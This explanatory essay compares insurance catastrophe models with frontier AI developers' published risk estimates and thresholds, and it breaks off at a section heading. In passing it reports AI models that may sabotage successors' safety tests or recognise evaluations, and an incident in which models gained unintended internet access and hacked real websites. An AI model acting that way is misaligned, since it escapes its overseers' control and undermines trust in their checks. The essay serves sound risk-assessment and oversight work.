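# Comparing and auditing risk estimates from different AI developers

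## Risk estimates in insurance and in frontier AI

A risk estimate is a statement of how likely a defined harm is, how large it would be, or both. It can be a number, a range or a verbal rating such as "very low". Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They assess a few possible catastrophes: attacks with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and harm from AI systems that escape human control. Each company mostly tests its own models with its own methods and describes the results in its own terms. An outsider who wants to compare two estimates has to find out whether they cover the same harm over the same period and use the same baseline. Auditing an estimate means checking whether the evidence supports it.

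Insurers have faced a version of this problem for decades. An insurer that wants to know what hurricanes could cost it next year can license software from several competing firms, run its list of insured buildings through each program, and get estimates that differ, sometimes widely.

Even the word "risk" needs defining, because standards use it differently. Safety standards such as ISO/IEC Guide 51 define it by the probability and severity of harm. ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good outcomes. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the safety definition for frontier AI, where the first aim is to protect people.

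### How a catastrophe model produces its numbers

For common losses, insurers can mostly extrapolate from past claims. A motor insurer has records of so many accidents that it can predict next year's claims fairly well, even as prices rise and cars get safer. Hurricanes are too rare for this, so insurers use catastrophe models. *What is a catastrophe model?*, an explainer from the actuarial consultancy Milliman, describes how modellers simulate thousands of possible years, including kinds of storms that nobody has yet seen, and calculate the losses in each. Hurricane Andrew caused $30 billion of losses in 1992 and made 11 insurers insolvent, while Katrina caused $87 billion in 2005 and bankrupted none. Milliman attributes the difference to insurers' adoption of the models between the two storms. Two storms are weak evidence for that causal claim, but the models are well established in the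 industry, and insurers use them to set premiums, buy reinsurance and satisfy rating agencies.

A catastrophe model has four parts. The event set is a catalogue of hypothetical storms, each with a path, a wind field and a frequency. The exposure is the insurer's list of the buildings it covers, with the location, construction, age and replacement cost of each. Vulnerability functions convert the wind speed at a building into the expected share of its value lost, which modellers call the mean damage ratio. The financial terms are the deductibles, limits and reinsurance contracts that determine who pays.

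The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Catastrophe Modeling Overview* (2019), a set of slides by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, works through the calculation for one house. A storm from the event set brings a peak gust of 120 mph to 101 Main Street. At that speed the vulnerability curve gives a mean damage ratio of 40%, so a building worth $1,000,000 suffers $400,000 of damage. The owner pays a $50,000 deductible and the insurer pays the remaining $350,000. Summing over all the buildings gives the insurer's loss from that storm, and repeating this for every storm gives a table of losses.

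All the headline numbers come from that table. A typical run covers 10,000 simulated years, but five are enough to show the arithmetic. The invented losses below are in millions of dollars, after policy terms, for an insurer with one group of houses on the coast and another inland.

| Simulated year | Loss from each storm | Largest single loss | Total for the year | Coast | Inland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
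| 1 | no storm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 and 40 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | no storm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 50 | 60 |

Average annual loss is the mean loss per year over all simulated years. Write Lᵢ for the total loss in year i and N for the number of years:

AAL = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / N = (0 + 20 + 70 + 0 + 110) / 5 = 40

Some vendors give each storm an annual rate instead of assigning it to a year. The average annual loss is then the sum of each storm's rate times its loss. Here each rate is 1/5, so the average is again (20 + 30 + 40 + 110) × 1/5 = 40.

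Exceedance probability is the chance that loss in a year is greater than a stated amount x:

EP(x) = (number of years with Lᵢ > x) / N

For x = 50, years 3 and 5 qualify, so the probability is 2/5, or 40%. This is the aggregate version, which adds up the losses from all the storms in a year. The occurrence version counts only years in which a single storm costs more than 50. Only year 5 had such a storm, so the probability is 1/5, or 20%. One firm's aggregate figure can therefore differ from another's occurrence figure even if the two firms agree about the risk.

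Insurers with the same average loss can also face different extremes. One that lost exactly 40 every year would have the same average as this one but no chance of losing more than 50. Exceedance probabilities, unlike averages, can't be added across parts of a portfolio. The coastal and inland houses each lose 20 a year on average, which adds up to 40. But the coastal houses never lose more than 50, the inland houses lose more than 50 in one year out of five, and the two together do in two years out of five. Nobody could calculate that 40% from the separate figures of 0% and 20% without the year-by-year table.

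### What frontier developers publish

No AI company publishes anything like that table. A company's most general document on risk is its safety framework, a policy on how it will identify and control catastrophic risk. Its main component is a set of capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before stronger safeguards become necessary. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new chemical or biological weapon capable of damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has Critical Capability Levels and, since version 3.1, Tracked Capability Levels. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the tracked levels prompt an assessment once a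 risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical.

A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and describes its test results and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's published argument about the catastrophic risk from its models, with evidence, safeguards and an overall rating. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering every model it has released and some that it uses only internally, and to explain whether the benefits justify the risk. In Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, the argument about sabotage by AI models rests partly on numbered claims. One is about what to expect given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, and another is about the results of tests for misaligned goals.

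Frontier AI developers state their conclusions about risk in words. In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage "very low, but not completely negligible". For the later Claude Mythos Preview, it used "very low, but higher than for previous models", and by August 2026 it had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes Muse Spark as having "acceptable levels of residual risks", and Meta used "moderate or lower risk" for a variant with stronger reasoning.

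Other documents address the same risks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an external review of one section of Anthropic's February report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The Business Times' *‘Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity’* reports that Anthropic also described risks to investors, devoting roughly 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of its stock-market prospectus to risk factors.

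Numerical probabilities exist too, but they mostly come from forecasters and individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites expert forecasts that put the probability of a catastrophe involving AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The Business Times quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as putting the probability of AI killing humans within a decade at more than 10%. These estimates cover AI in general and don't isolate the contribution of any one company's model, which a risk report is supposed to assess.

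### From capability to harm

A capability threshold is only the start of a risk estimate. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, and that most published attempts go no further than these scores. A full model would lay out the steps from the source of danger to the harm and estimate how likely and severe each step is.

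In a misuse pathway, a model has a dangerous capability, a person tries to exploit it, the safeguards (refusals, filters on dangerous answers, account monitoring) fail to stop them, and the attack succeeds. In an autonomous pathway, the model itself takes the harmful action, for instance by corrupting its successor's safety tests, and a different set of safeguards (monitoring, code review, access limits) fails to stop it.

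The misuse pathway can be illustrated with another set of invented numbers. Suppose that ten groups a year seriously attempt an attack with a model's help. In 10% of cases the model can supply what the group lacked, in 5% of those the safeguards fail, and 10% of the attempts that get this far end in mass casualties. The expected number of catastrophes a year is 10 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or one every 200 years on average. Multiplying this by the average number of deaths per catastrophe gives a rough counterpart to average annual loss. The attempts correspond to the event set, the people in harm's way to the exposure, and the safeguards in part to the vulnerability function. Financial terms such as deductibles have no obvious counterpart.

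The same harm can have several correct risk figures, depending on the comparison. Absolute risk is the total probability or expected size of a harm from all causes. Marginal risk is the increase over a stated baseline. In an invented example, the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1.0% today, 0.9% without one developer's models but with all its competitors', and 0.5% without any AI. The absolute risk is 1.0%. AI as a whole adds 0.5 percentage points, and the single developer adds 0.1 points to the risk that would exist with only its competitors' models. Someone who saw only the 0.1 figure could easily mistake it for the chance of an attack.

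In its policy, Anthropic commits to analysing, for each threat, the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. This is narrower than the world total above because it covers only Anthropic's own models. The policy reserves the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risks that other companies' systems unavoidably pose. If that argument is a major part of a decision to proceed, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the risk report. The threshold for new biological weapons uses another baseline, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes with approval that the August 2026 report covers both absolute and marginal risk.

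### Doubt about a number and doubt about the model

In the earlier chain of invented numbers, the 5% failure rate for safeguards might be 20% instead, which would raise the result fourfold, to 0.02 a year. This is parameter uncertainty, where the analyst accepts the form of the model but doubts a value in it. More testing of the safeguards would narrow the range of plausible failure rates.

Structural uncertainty concerns whether the chain has the right form. A group might steal the trained model and run it without safeguards, a route the chain leaves out. The steps might also depend on one another. Groups skilled enough to defeat the safeguards are probably also the most likely to complete an attack, so a 10% success rate for attempts in general could be far too low for them. A wider range around the 5% would not account for either mistake. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work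 on quantifying AI risk tends to neglect dependencies between steps.

Catastrophe modellers make a related distinction between primary uncertainty, about whether an event happens, and secondary uncertainty, about how much it costs if it does. Both describe uncertainty within a single model. Comparing vendors' models reveals further uncertainty, about parameter values and about what a model should include. In the versions that Guy Carpenter described in 2019, the vendor AIR assumed by default that 5% of homes had cover for storm surge. A user with better information could argue for a different value of this parameter. AIR and its rival RMS disagreed about what to include in the model's allowance for rising costs after a disaster. AIR included building materials and labour, whereas RMS also included inflated claims and complications of the kind seen after Katrina, such as levee breaches.

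The precision of a model's output hides how uncertain it is. The Guy Carpenter slides quote a joke by John Major, one of the firm's analysts, that when a model puts the hundred-year loss at $1,117,243,572, the figure really means about $1 billion, though the loss could be $600 million or maybe $2 billion.

### The missing loss record

Insurers, like AI developers, have to estimate some risks from limited data. Catastrophe models exist because hurricane data are scarce, and the Guy Carpenter slides list limited historical records and limited claims data among the main sources of error. Insurers also model terrorism, where the risk comes from human adversaries. But hurricane modellers have more than a century of landfall records, and they can calibrate their damage curves against claims from many moderate storms. This lets them check parts of the model against experience before the worst storm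 arrives. Milliman finds that results vary more between models for flood and wildfire, where modellers have had less time to make such checks.

The main reason to be careful with the insurance analogy is that catastrophic harm from AI has almost no loss record. In its report on the Gemini 3 Pro model, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data", and treats them as a rough guide to magnitude and a way to prioritise scenarios. Lesser incidents do happen. For example, The Business Times mentions a report that an OpenAI model breached Australia's health-system database. But it is unclear how much we can learn from such incidents about far larger ones. Moderate and extreme hurricanes follow the same physics, but nobody has shown a comparable link between a data breach and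 a catastrophe.

The measurements at the start of the chain also have problems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in its earlier risk reports, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The company also warns in its prospectus that models may recognise when they are being evaluated. This problem, which does not arise in roof inspections, limits what the tests can establish about safety.

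### The study of twelve safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most systematic assessment of how far developers had got towards putting numbers on these chains. It scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had kept a promise, made around the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, to publish one. Each company received between 0% and 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

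None of the twelve providers published probability or severity scores for its risk models, meaning the routes to harm it described. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of various harms from "low" to "very high" but did not tie the ratings to a route. NVIDIA defined risk as likelihood times severity times observability, but did not seem to apply the formula to any scenario. xAI and OpenAI put figures on severity alone. xAI wrote of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI wrote of death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No provider expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability, so an outsider could not tell how likely such an event would have to be before the company stopped.

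The percentages deserve less weight than that finding. Stelling and colleagues measured companies against an ideal, and they scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not its quality. They work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of the third-ranked company, G42. Rankings also change with the method. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but on another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. The study covered only frameworks, so a number in a system card or a risk report would not have counted.

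At least three of the twelve companies have published more since the study by Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic introduced risk reports in version 3 of its policy, in February 2026; the study had assessed version 2.2. On April 8, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the Muse Spark report and a replacement for the framework the study had scored. The replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and Meta has since tested a later model against it in the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. Google DeepMind has added its tracked capability levels. Outsiders now have considerably more evidence and argument to examine than the twelve frameworks gave them, but Anthropic and Meta still express their overall ratings in words ("low" or "acceptable"), without probabilities.

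## Establishing what each published estimate measures

A rating of "low" from one developer and "moderate or lower" from another might describe the same danger or have almost nothing in common. Before comparing two estimates, a reader needs to establish seven things about each. The checklist below goes through all seven for Anthropic's February 2026 rating of the risk of sabotage by its AI models.

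| What to establish | Question | Anthropic's sabotage rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and severity cut-off | What outcome counts, and how bad must it be? | An AI model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions and makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Period | Over what length of time? | None given with the rating |
| AI models covered | Which models, as of what date? | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6, with a shorter analysis of others |
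| Deployment covered | Public release, internal use or both? | Use inside Anthropic, at other AI developers and in governments |
| Safeguards assumed | Which protections does the estimate rely on? | Internal monitoring, security controls and audits for dangerous goals |
| Baseline | Risk compared with what? | Two baselines in the analysis, one rating in the summary |
| Form of answer | Probability, expected harm, threshold crossed or verbal rating? | Verbal: "very low but not negligible" |

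Without a stated time period, a reader can't tell whether "very low" describes the risk over the months until the next report or over the whole time the models are in use. The type of harm also differs, because sabotage matters here for making a later catastrophe more likely, whereas a biological attack is itself a catastrophe. Anthropic gives a 50% proportional increase in that likelihood as an example. If the chance of a later catastrophe were, hypothetically, 2%, such sabotage would raise it to 3%, so a 1% chance of sabotage would add only 0.01 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. That 1% therefore isn't comparable to another developer's estimate of a 1% chance of a mass-casualty attack.

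The models a report covers depend on its date. Under Anthropic's policy, a risk report describes the position on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. The report published on 14 August described the position on 15 July, the earliest date allowed. It also included an unreleased system called Model 2, which, according to Axios, Anthropic uses heavily for its own work. An estimate limited to released products would omit such a system.

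Safeguards can turn out to be weaker than a developer assumed when estimating risk. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and listed filters that check conversations in real time among its protections. The Next Web writes that, according to the August report, contractors had 133 million exchanges over eleven months with the bioweapon filters off, and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict.

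Anthropic has used "absolute risk" in two ways. In the February report, it meant the risk across the whole industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July, it means the risk that remains after Anthropic's own safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that five similar developers each create an independent 0.1% chance of a catastrophe per year. The absolute risk would be about 0.5% under the February definition and 0.1% under the July definition.

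Saying that a model has crossed a capability threshold is different from rating the risk it poses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, places its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, Astra can discover new security flaws and turn them into attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems with little human direction, given suitable tools and access. If OpenAI cut off all access to Astra, the model would still have that capability, but the risk to everyone else would fall. Anthropic's "low" describes risk after safeguards, so it does not contradict OpenAI's "Critical". In August, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out critical capabilities, which was a statement about its evidence and a weaker claim than saying that the model meets the threshold.

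### Converting period, baseline and severity

Arithmetic can remove some of these differences. For example, hypothetical developer A reports a 0.5% total chance of a mass-casualty attack over six months, while hypothetical developer B reports that its models raise the annual chance by 0.4 percentage points above a baseline of 0.6%.

To convert A's figure to a year, let p be the chance over a period t. If the risk stays constant and one period doesn't affect the next, the chance over a longer period T is

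P(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^(T/t)

For A this gives 1 − 0.995² = 0.009975, or about 1.0% a year. B's total is 0.6% + 0.4% = 1.0%. So the developers agree about the total if both count the same attacks. They may still disagree about how much each adds, since A hasn't said what the chance would be without its models.

The assumption of constant risk is doubtful for companies that release stronger models several times a year. If a new model doubled A's risk to 1.0% in the second half of the year, the annual risk would be 1 − 0.995 × 0.99, or about 1.5%.

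By the same formula, Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of AI killing humans within a decade comes to more than about 1% a year. The expert forecast of a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, which the Forecasting Research Institute cites, comes to roughly 0.08% a year. The annual figures still differ more than tenfold, so the gap must come from a different definition of harm or a real disagreement.

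Severity is harder to convert. Suppose that B counts only attacks at least ten times as deadly as those at A's cut-off. To compare the two, someone has to estimate how often the smaller attacks happen, and B has published nothing about them. A common assumption for extreme events is a power-law tail, in which the annual chance of a harm greater than x falls in proportion to x^(−α). The exponent α says how quickly larger events become rarer. At α = 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare. B's figure at A's cut-off is then

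1.0% × 10^α

This is about 3.2% with an exponent of 0.5 and 10% with an exponent of 1. It can't be less than 1.0%, because every attack above the higher cut-off is also above the lower one. But we can no longer tell from the disclosure whether B's estimate is close to A's, three times as high or ten times as high.

The baseline and the increase may have different exponents. AI might help mostly with the largest attacks, which would give the increase a lower exponent than the baseline. If the baseline's exponent is 1 and the increase's is 0.5, B's baseline becomes 6.0% at A's cut-off and its increase becomes about 1.3 percentage points. B's models then account for about a sixth of the total, compared with two-fifths at B's own cut-off.

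Developers' actual cut-offs are at least this far apart. OpenAI's framework refers to "thousands" of casualties and "hundreds of billions" of dollars. If those mean at least 2,000 casualties and $200 billion, its cut-off is about 20 times xAI's hundred deaths and 200 times xAI's $1 billion. With an exponent of 1, the converted figure would differ tenfold depending on whether the conversion used people or dollars.

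Anthropic's policy sets no general numerical cut-off for "catastrophic risk". It uses the term in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves the specific thresholds in laws such as California's SB 53 to separate documents. Anthropic's descriptions of severity also differ between documents. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the February report described damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the July policy includes damage comparable to COVID-19.

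### Differences between capability thresholds

In many disclosures, developers report only whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all assess biological and chemical weapons risks, but they set different thresholds.

Anthropic has two thresholds in this domain. A model crosses the threshold for non-novel weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it. The threshold for novel weapons concerns models that could replace scarce specialists on a well-funded team. Anthropic gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities, and suggests that the scarce specialists number in the hundreds.

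Biological and chemical capabilities are one of three areas covered by OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The High threshold for this area concerns enabling novices to create such threats. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million novices, that is the difference between a hundred people and a million. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is similarly unclear about how much help counts as significant.

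Google DeepMind's framework defines both "tracked" and "critical" capability levels. A report that a model has reached a level could therefore mean only that it has reached a tracked one, and that the company must assess the model more closely.

A model can cross one company's threshold without crossing another's. For example, a model that could teach a biology graduate to make a known toxin but could not help spread it might meet OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns creating a threat, but not Anthropic's, which also requires help with deploying the threat. A model that could replace a scarce specialist on a well-funded team, but whose advice was too advanced for a novice to use, would cross Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons and could still miss OpenAI's High threshold.

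OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold may have no counterpart at Anthropic. OpenAI has placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, but Anthropic's four thresholds cover the two kinds of chemical and biological weapon, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Zvi finds it odd that the August report left cyber risks out of its core threats, although he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. Because Anthropic has no cyber threshold, the fact that none of its models has crossed one doesn't show that they are weaker at hacking.

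OpenAI also describes cyber risk differently for different purposes. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers to entry. A model could create that risk well before it could break into well-protected systems unaided. Readers therefore need to check which document an OpenAI statement refers to.

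Developers also revise their thresholds. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons in May, saying that the new version better tracks the threat of concern. Zvi considers the replacement of scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries that the new wording covers only that scenario. For example, a model that made a team's existing specialists much faster might not count. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra had come near the Critical threshold. A record of a threshold crossing should therefore give the framework version as well as the model.

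Zvi doubts that companies apply the definitions literally. He expects a company to change a threshold or find a way round it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it falls just short of the definition. If he is right, an announced crossing partly reflects the company's own judgement of the danger, so two announcements would not be fully comparable even if the companies used identical definitions.

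### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

Verbal ratings are difficult to compare even within one company. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the sabotage risk from models in use that summer as very low. Anthropic gave sabotage much the same rating in February 2026. In August 2026 it gave a rating of "low", but for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings.

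Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason for rating the risk "low" rather than "very low". According to Zvi's account of the report, Anthropic's own argument still supported "very low", but the company chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased. The two explanations are compatible, since the incidents gave Anthropic reason to doubt its monitoring. Zvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI.

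Greater uncertainty about a safety argument can raise a company's risk estimate even when the argument stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% if the argument is right and 1% if it is wrong. When the company is 99% confident in the argument, the overall chance is 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 1%, or about 0.02%. If its confidence falls to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 0.11%, more than five times as high.

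The ratings also cover different things. The February definition of sabotage included innocent mistakes by an AI model in a high-stakes situation, but Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, and the August report both excluded them. Other things equal, removing a source of harm should lower the risk. The rating rose anyway, so the increase under February's definition may have been larger than the change in the rating's wording suggests.

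Part of the increase may come from differences in the models assessed. The February analysis concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, whereas the August report included Model 2. According to Zvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, the company's leading released model. A more capable model could do more damage if it were misaligned. However, Anthropic's published reason for the increase was uncertainty, and the two ratings alone don't distinguish the effect of uncertainty from that of new capabilities.

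It is also unclear how far apart "low" and "very low" are. In February Anthropic rated automated research "very low" and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary then called all four risks low, including the three just rated very low. Zvi says he would choose "low" for misalignment even if he accepted Anthropic's main claims, because the model behind them is so uncertain. He adds that one component was already rated "low", so the total could hardly be lower. The change is good evidence that Anthropic became less confident between February and August, but it doesn't show whether the company thinks the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

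### The dispute over publishing numbers

The New York City Council asked four AI developers about numerical risk estimates at a hearing on 5 October 2026. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, reported the developers' answers in Spanish.

Alice Friend of Google made the clearest case against precise figures. She said the company uses specific frameworks to detect dangerous capabilities, but the science is not yet rigorous enough to assign precise probabilities to certain catastrophic risks. Shane Cahill of Meta described a safety system with several layers. When asked about quantifying the risks, he said he did not want to be imprecise.

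Logan Graham of Anthropic was more favourable, saying that his company had spent four years working on quantifying risk, including biological and cyber risks, though he called the process intricate. He also said that Anthropic's reports explain how likely it thinks certain threats are. According to the company's policy page, its risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

The February report rates likelihood in words rather than numbers. For example, it rates sabotage with a large effect as "very unlikely" if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people closely review what they produce, but "highly plausible" if models routinely do significant technical work with very little oversight. These ratings show what the estimate depends on, but readers can't apply the conversions described above to them, because "highly plausible" can't be multiplied by ten or put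 on an annual basis.

Touzet and colleagues want developers to produce full risk models, which would let a reader see which step between capability and harm accounts for a disagreement between estimates. Outsiders also need developers to state their risk tolerance as a severity and a probability, but Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve frameworks did so.

At the hearing, for example, Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked the companies to commit under oath not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that the company would not release models it did not consider safe, and that it had delayed releases before to strengthen safeguards. Without a stated risk tolerance, the company alone decides what counts as safe.

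Friend's objection is strong because nobody can check a claimed probability of 0.3% when there is almost no record of losses. People may also repeat a published figure without its caveats, and readers may take guesses of 0.3% from one company and 0.6% from another as proof that the second is twice as dangerous.

But the objection is to precise probabilities, and a developer could instead publish a range, such as 0.01% to 1% a year, along with the definition of harm and the reasons for each end. Publishing a range that wide would be uncomfortable, but readers would still learn more from it than from "very low", which could mean either end of the range. The verbal rating is based on the same poor evidence, so using words instead of numbers doesn't make the estimate more rigorous.

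Developers could also begin with the steps they can measure, such as how often attempts to get past a filter succeed and how much of their models' internal activity they monitor. The number of groups that will attempt an attack and the chance that an attempt causes mass casualties are much harder to estimate. If developers published figures for the measurable steps and ranges for the others, readers could replace a range they doubted with their own and see how much the result changed.

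## Matching components that are missing or grouped differently

Two developers can define a harm identically, use the same period and baseline, and still include different components in their totals. One might count attacks that use stolen weights (the trained parameters of a model, which a thief could run without the developer's safeguards) while the other leaves them out. A reconciliation table shows such differences by listing the components of several estimates under common headings and marking what each estimate omits.

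To build a comparison table, a reader lists every component each modeller names and looks for headings that fit all the lists. Where one modeller has divided a heading more finely, the reader adds the parts together. Splitting a combined figure is harder because it requires information about the parts, so the common headings usually end up as coarse as those of the least detailed estimate. Each cell then gets one of four marks.

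| Mark | Meaning | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|
| Included | The total contains an amount for this component | Compares the amounts |
| Excluded | The modeller states that the total leaves it out | Removes it from the other estimate, or adds an amount here |
| Assumed zero | The modeller considered it and counted nothing | Checks the reason |
| Undisclosed | Nobody outside can tell whether the total contains it, or how much | Works out how large it could be |

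A modeller who assumes a component is zero is making a claim about its size that could be wrong. Excluding the component involves no such claim, but the two are easy to confuse because neither adds anything to the total.

### Losses that hurricane models omit or treat separately

Storm surge is seawater that a hurricane drives inland. Many home insurance policies cover wind damage but not flooding, so modellers have to decide how much of the water damage insurers will pay for. If a user of the AIR model changed its default share of homes with surge cover from 5% to 0%, that would be an assumed zero, whereas a model with no surge calculation excludes the loss.

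Demand surge is the rise in repair costs when thousands of owners need builders and materials at once. AIR and RMS disagreed about what counted as demand surge, so two cells marked "included" can still cover different losses. Claims-handling costs are what the insurer spends on adjusters, investigators and lawyers. These aren't damage to buildings, and an insurer may estimate them outside the catastrophe model.

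Missing or differently grouped components can greatly affect a comparison even if the totals look alike. In this invented example, two models estimate average annual loss for the same insurer, in millions of dollars.

| Component | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wind damage | 40 | 39 |
| Storm surge | Excluded | 6 |
| Demand surge | Adds 10% | Excluded |
| Claims handling | Adds a further 5% | Excluded |
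| Published total | 40 × 1.10 × 1.05 = 46.2 | 39 + 6 = 45 |

The totals are within 3% of each other, but only because the omissions happen to be of similar size. If the insurer borrows Y's figure for storm surge and X's percentages for the other two components, the completed totals are

X: (40 + 6) × 1.10 × 1.05 = 53.1

Y: (39 + 6) × 1.10 × 1.05 = 52.0

Averaging the published totals would have given 45.6, more than 6 below either completed figure. Even when two models agree, both estimates can be too low.

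Demand surge and claims handling multiply the other losses here, so their dollar amounts depend on what else the total includes. A flat 10% is also a simplification, because builders are scarcer after a very large hurricane than after a moderate one. An insurer estimating the exceedance probability of an extreme loss would need a separate percentage for each storm.

### Three earthquake models for Chile

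Matching gets harder when the components are steps in a calculation. *Hazard validation of vendor catastrophe models with application to reinsurance* (Styles, 2016) describes a comparison of three vendors' earthquake models for one insurance company in Chile. Styles worked at the reinsurer Aspen Re, which needed to know which model to use for pricing or whether to blend them.

The comparison used the 250-year loss before policy terms are applied, which is the amount the company has a 1-in-250 chance of exceeding in any year. The models differed by up to 60%, or $2.5 billion, but the base for the percentage is unclear. If it is the lowest estimate, the lowest and highest estimates are about $4.2 billion and $6.7 billion. If it is the highest, they are about $1.7 billion and $4.2 billion.

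Styles begins by comparing how often the three models generate earthquakes of a given size, first for all of Chile and then around Santiago, where the company has its greatest exposure. One possible check is to fit a statistical distribution for extreme events to the historical record and see whether the models fall within its 90% confidence intervals. The record is only one version of what could have happened, so a model can depart from it somewhat without being wrong.

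The next step compares maps of peak ground acceleration, a measure of how hard the ground shakes. Model A's figures already include the effect of soil, which can amplify shaking, while Model B's are for rock. Styles could not establish which kind of figure Model C produces.

Suppose that soil at a site amplifies shaking by 40%. A gives 0.42 g with soil included, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and B gives 0.30 g without it. Although A's figure is much higher, the two agree once B's includes soil, because 0.30 × 1.4 = 0.42 g. If C gives 0.36 g and its vendor hasn't said whether that includes soil, the figure to compare with A's could be 0.36 g, which is 14% lower, or 0.36 × 1.4 = 0.50 g, which is 20% higher.

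Styles asks, without answering, whether an analyst could remove the effect of soil from A's figures or add it to B's. This should be possible if a vendor discloses the soil factor used at each site. An average factor for the whole country would be a poor substitute, partly because soft soil tends to amplify weak shaking more than strong shaking. B's losses may also include the effect of soil even though its maps show rock, since the model could apply that effect later, just before it calculates damage.

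Soil may also explain little of the 60% gap. The models use different equations to predict ground motion and weight them differently. The estimates also depend on how vulnerable the buildings are, which Styles leaves to another specialist in the three-month project.

### The structure of Anthropic's August 2026 estimate

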